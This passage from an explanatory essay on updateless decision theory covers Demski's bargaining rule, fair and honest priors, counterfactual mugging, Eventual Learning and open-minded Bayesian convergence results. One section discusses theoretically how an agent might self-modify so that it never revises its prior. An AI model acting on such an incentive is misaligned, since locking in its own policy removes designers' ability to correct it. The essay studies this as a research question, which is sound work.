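| Updating | 90 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Updateless, with even odds | 0 / 200 | 180 / 200 |
| Bargaining | 90 / 100 | 180 / 200 |

In the original example, no policy can improve on the fallback for one set of values without making things worse for the other, so the bargaining AI makes whichever thing turns out to matter. In the variant, it makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, which doubles the result for both sets of values. The AI therefore keeps the benefit of planning across branches when both sets of values gain from it.

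A standard theorem implies that the policy from such a bargain also maximises expected utility under *some* prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, and calls the prior that represents the agent's beliefs the honest prior. In the original example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19, or about 53%, instead of 50%. Under that prior, sacrificing puppies for rainbows no longer increases expected utility.

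One unresolved problem with the rule arises when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, so that any gain under one is a loss under the other. Every policy that avoids a loss under both then has a product of gains equal to zero, and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and policies that would be better under all the remaining hypotheses. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning generates a very broad set of hypotheses, and suggests that designers choose a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values and restrict the bargaining to it.

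A commenter noticed another flaw, which is easier to repair. The product of two losses is positive. In the original example, an AI that made neither puppies nor rainbows would fall short of the fallback by 90 and by 100, for a product of 9,000, so the formula alone would rank this outcome above the fallback. The rule must also require that no hypothesis does worse than under the fallback.

The result also depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying Omega leaves the agent worse off under tails than the fallback would, so it refuses even a single counterfactual mugging. If "the coin is fair" is one hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays every week forever. Demski suggests weighting each gain by the probability of its hypothesis, which reduces this dependence, but in the coin case the division still determines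 whether the agent pays.

In reply to a commenter who defended making only rainbows, Demski argued that we can know the bargaining policy is better by our true values, whatever they are. The bargaining policy is at least as good as the updating policy under each hypothesis, but it is not always better than the ordinary updateless policy. In the original example, if rainbows matter, the ordinary updateless policy achieves 200 and the bargaining policy achieves 100. Bargaining lowers the best possible result but prevents the agent from getting nothing.

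### The incentive to undo a revision

The main objection to all these proposals is that they can make an agent dynamically inconsistent. After revising its prior, the agent may act differently from how it would have chosen in advance. If it expects this, it has a reason to modify itself so that it never revises its prior.

In the first week, the agent with a one-year delay still gives heads even odds under its evaluation prior when it faces the reused coin, so each payment appears to be worth $4,950. Over ten years, or 520 weeks, it expects to refuse 468 times. Under its present evaluation prior and without discounting, those refusals have an expected cost of about $2.3 million. It should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for a device that forces it to keep paying Omega. A longer delay reduces the expected cost but doesn't remove the incentive to buy such a device.

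Demski replied in a 2024 essay that updateless agents might have such incentives too. Demski and colleagues have since proved that agents that choose a whole policy at once do not. For agents that choose each response separately, their proof needs much stronger assumptions. It assumes that a self-modification can change only one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice about as well as if it already knew what that choice would be.

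Demski's other answer starts with a thought experiment in which designers know exactly what humans value and only have to choose a prior for an updateless AI. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in, and if it already includes too much evidence, the AI will turn down trades that people would endorse. The essay's imaginary critic recommends using people's own prior, but nobody can write it down.

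Suppose the designers have narrowed the prior down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is correct. If the AI gives the wrong candidate even half the weight, the result will be a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. The critic agrees that this AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski replies that people are still working out which prior they endorse, so they too have a reason to revise the one they use.

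Demski's argument gives an agent a reason to want some revisions in advance. If the agent expects its later judgement about priors to be better, it won't want to prevent itself from acting on that judgement. But the argument doesn't justify every revision that Eventual Learning requires. An agent that has reflected fully and is certain that even odds were right for Omega's coin has no doubt about which prior it endorses, so the argument gives it no reason to stop paying after a year.

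Uncertainty about the right prior does not always require a new decision rule. As with uncertainty about values, an ordinary updateless agent can observe which prior is right and act on it, unless a candidate prior also gives weight to what the agent does in cases where that prior is incorrect.

### What to update on

In the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT*, Soto objected that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. An agent that updates may fall into a trap designed to exploit updating, while one that never updates is stuck with its prior forever. Restricting updates to the question of which beliefs the agent endorses doesn't solve the problem, because someone could punish the agent for updating on that too.

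Alice's game is a small example of the problem. She sees her opponent dare whether that opponent is crazy or a normal one exploiting her, so no rule that uses only her observations can make her swerve against the crazy opponent and hold firm against the normal one.

Demski was willing to assume such punishments away, provided the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when they occurred. Demski added that an agent that pays Omega a limited number of times gets some of the benefit of planning ahead without sacrificing too much in one branch. Soto replied that this only divides the decisions into two groups, because in each decision the agent still either uses the information or forgoes it, and has to accept the drawback of that choice.

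Soto would therefore rather study the priors people actually have, and the traps they are likely to meet, than look for a rule that works everywhere. Demski thinks simplified theories can still be useful, as Newton's theory of gravity remained useful after Einstein's. Soto's point holds for the choice of delay in Eventual Learning, which allows a delay of one week or of a thousand years. The right delay depends on which deals the agent will meet.

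*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* goes further and questions whether an agent should value consistency so highly when its prior may be mistaken. One of the two remedies it considers is a special prior under which almost every commitment looks bad until the agent is knowledgeable.

The other is to begin with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. The agent updates as usual, but uses its current knowledge to choose policies for the future and commits to them. It commits to paying in Omega's game if it hears about the game before the toss, but refuses to pay if it first hears about it after the coin lands tails.

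This agent's commitments can reflect much more knowledge than an original prior would. But if it can modify itself freely, it may start as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. The post concedes that this could recreate many of the problems of updateless agents, and that a long series of self-modifications might produce a policy that nobody can understand.

### Comparison with Berk's correction

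In Berk's setting, the agent shifts its probability towards the best-fitting hypotheses it already has. The proposals change the evaluation prior in different ways:

| Method | Adds missing hypotheses? | What changes the weights | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | No | Fit to the data | Beliefs concentrate on the best fit, under Berk's conditions |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Yes | New ideas and principles for setting priors | None yet |
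| Eventual Learning | No | Fit to the data, after a delay | The same as for updating, but later |
| Learning-UDT | No | Nothing | Unknown whether a rich enough prior exists |
| Bargaining | No | The terms of the bargain | None, but no hypothesis does worse than under the updating policy |

Berk's theorem extends easily to Eventual Learning, because the agent's evaluation prior at time t is the posterior that an updating agent would have had at an earlier date f(t). If the data and the model class meet Berk's conditions, this prior concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses as f(t) grows. The limits of Berk's result also apply, so the prior never gives weight to a hypothesis that the agent left out, and the best-fitting hypotheses can still lead to bad decisions.

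Only open-minded updatelessness can supply a missing hypothesis. Alice needs only to think of a rival model, whereas the agents in economists' theories of model replacement must find that it fits better. The closest convergence results are about prediction. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) studies updating agents that add hypotheses as they are proposed, an approach that Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed in 2016.

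If someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis, and the number of additions is finite, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, because after the last addition it is an ordinary Bayesian with a correct model. But the additions may never end. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has the true hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a posterior probability of 20%. Each time, the agent's probability of tails is at least 20%, twice the true value, so its predictions never converge.

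Limiting the total *prior* probability available for new hypotheses does not prevent this. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the record has a probability of about one in a million under the true hypothesis. A hypothesis designed afterwards to fit the record exactly gives it a probability of 1. With a prior of only one in a million, the new hypothesis therefore gets about as much posterior weight as the true one would with a prior near 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a stream of such hypotheses can keep the agent's predictions wrong forever.

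They restore convergence by having the agent treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis gets no credit for fitting old evidence. Its prior comes from a limited reserve of probability. A new hypothesis with a prior of one in a million then starts with a posterior of about one in a million, and can gain weight only by predicting future tosses well. Like other ways of adding hypotheses midway, this sacrifices some consistency, because the agent's probability for a future event can change when it adds a hypothesis, even without new evidence.

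An open-minded updateless agent takes a greater risk by asking what prior it should have had at the start. In ordinary problems, it weights each hypothesis by that prior times the likelihood of everything it has seen since. A newly invented hypothesis therefore gets full credit for fitting data the agent had already seen. If new hypotheses keep coming, the agent can be misled in the way Sterkenburg and de Heide describe, unless its principles give extremely low priors to hypotheses tailored to the data. Their repair is for agents that update and predict, and nobody has extended it to agents that must also weigh cross-branch payoffs.
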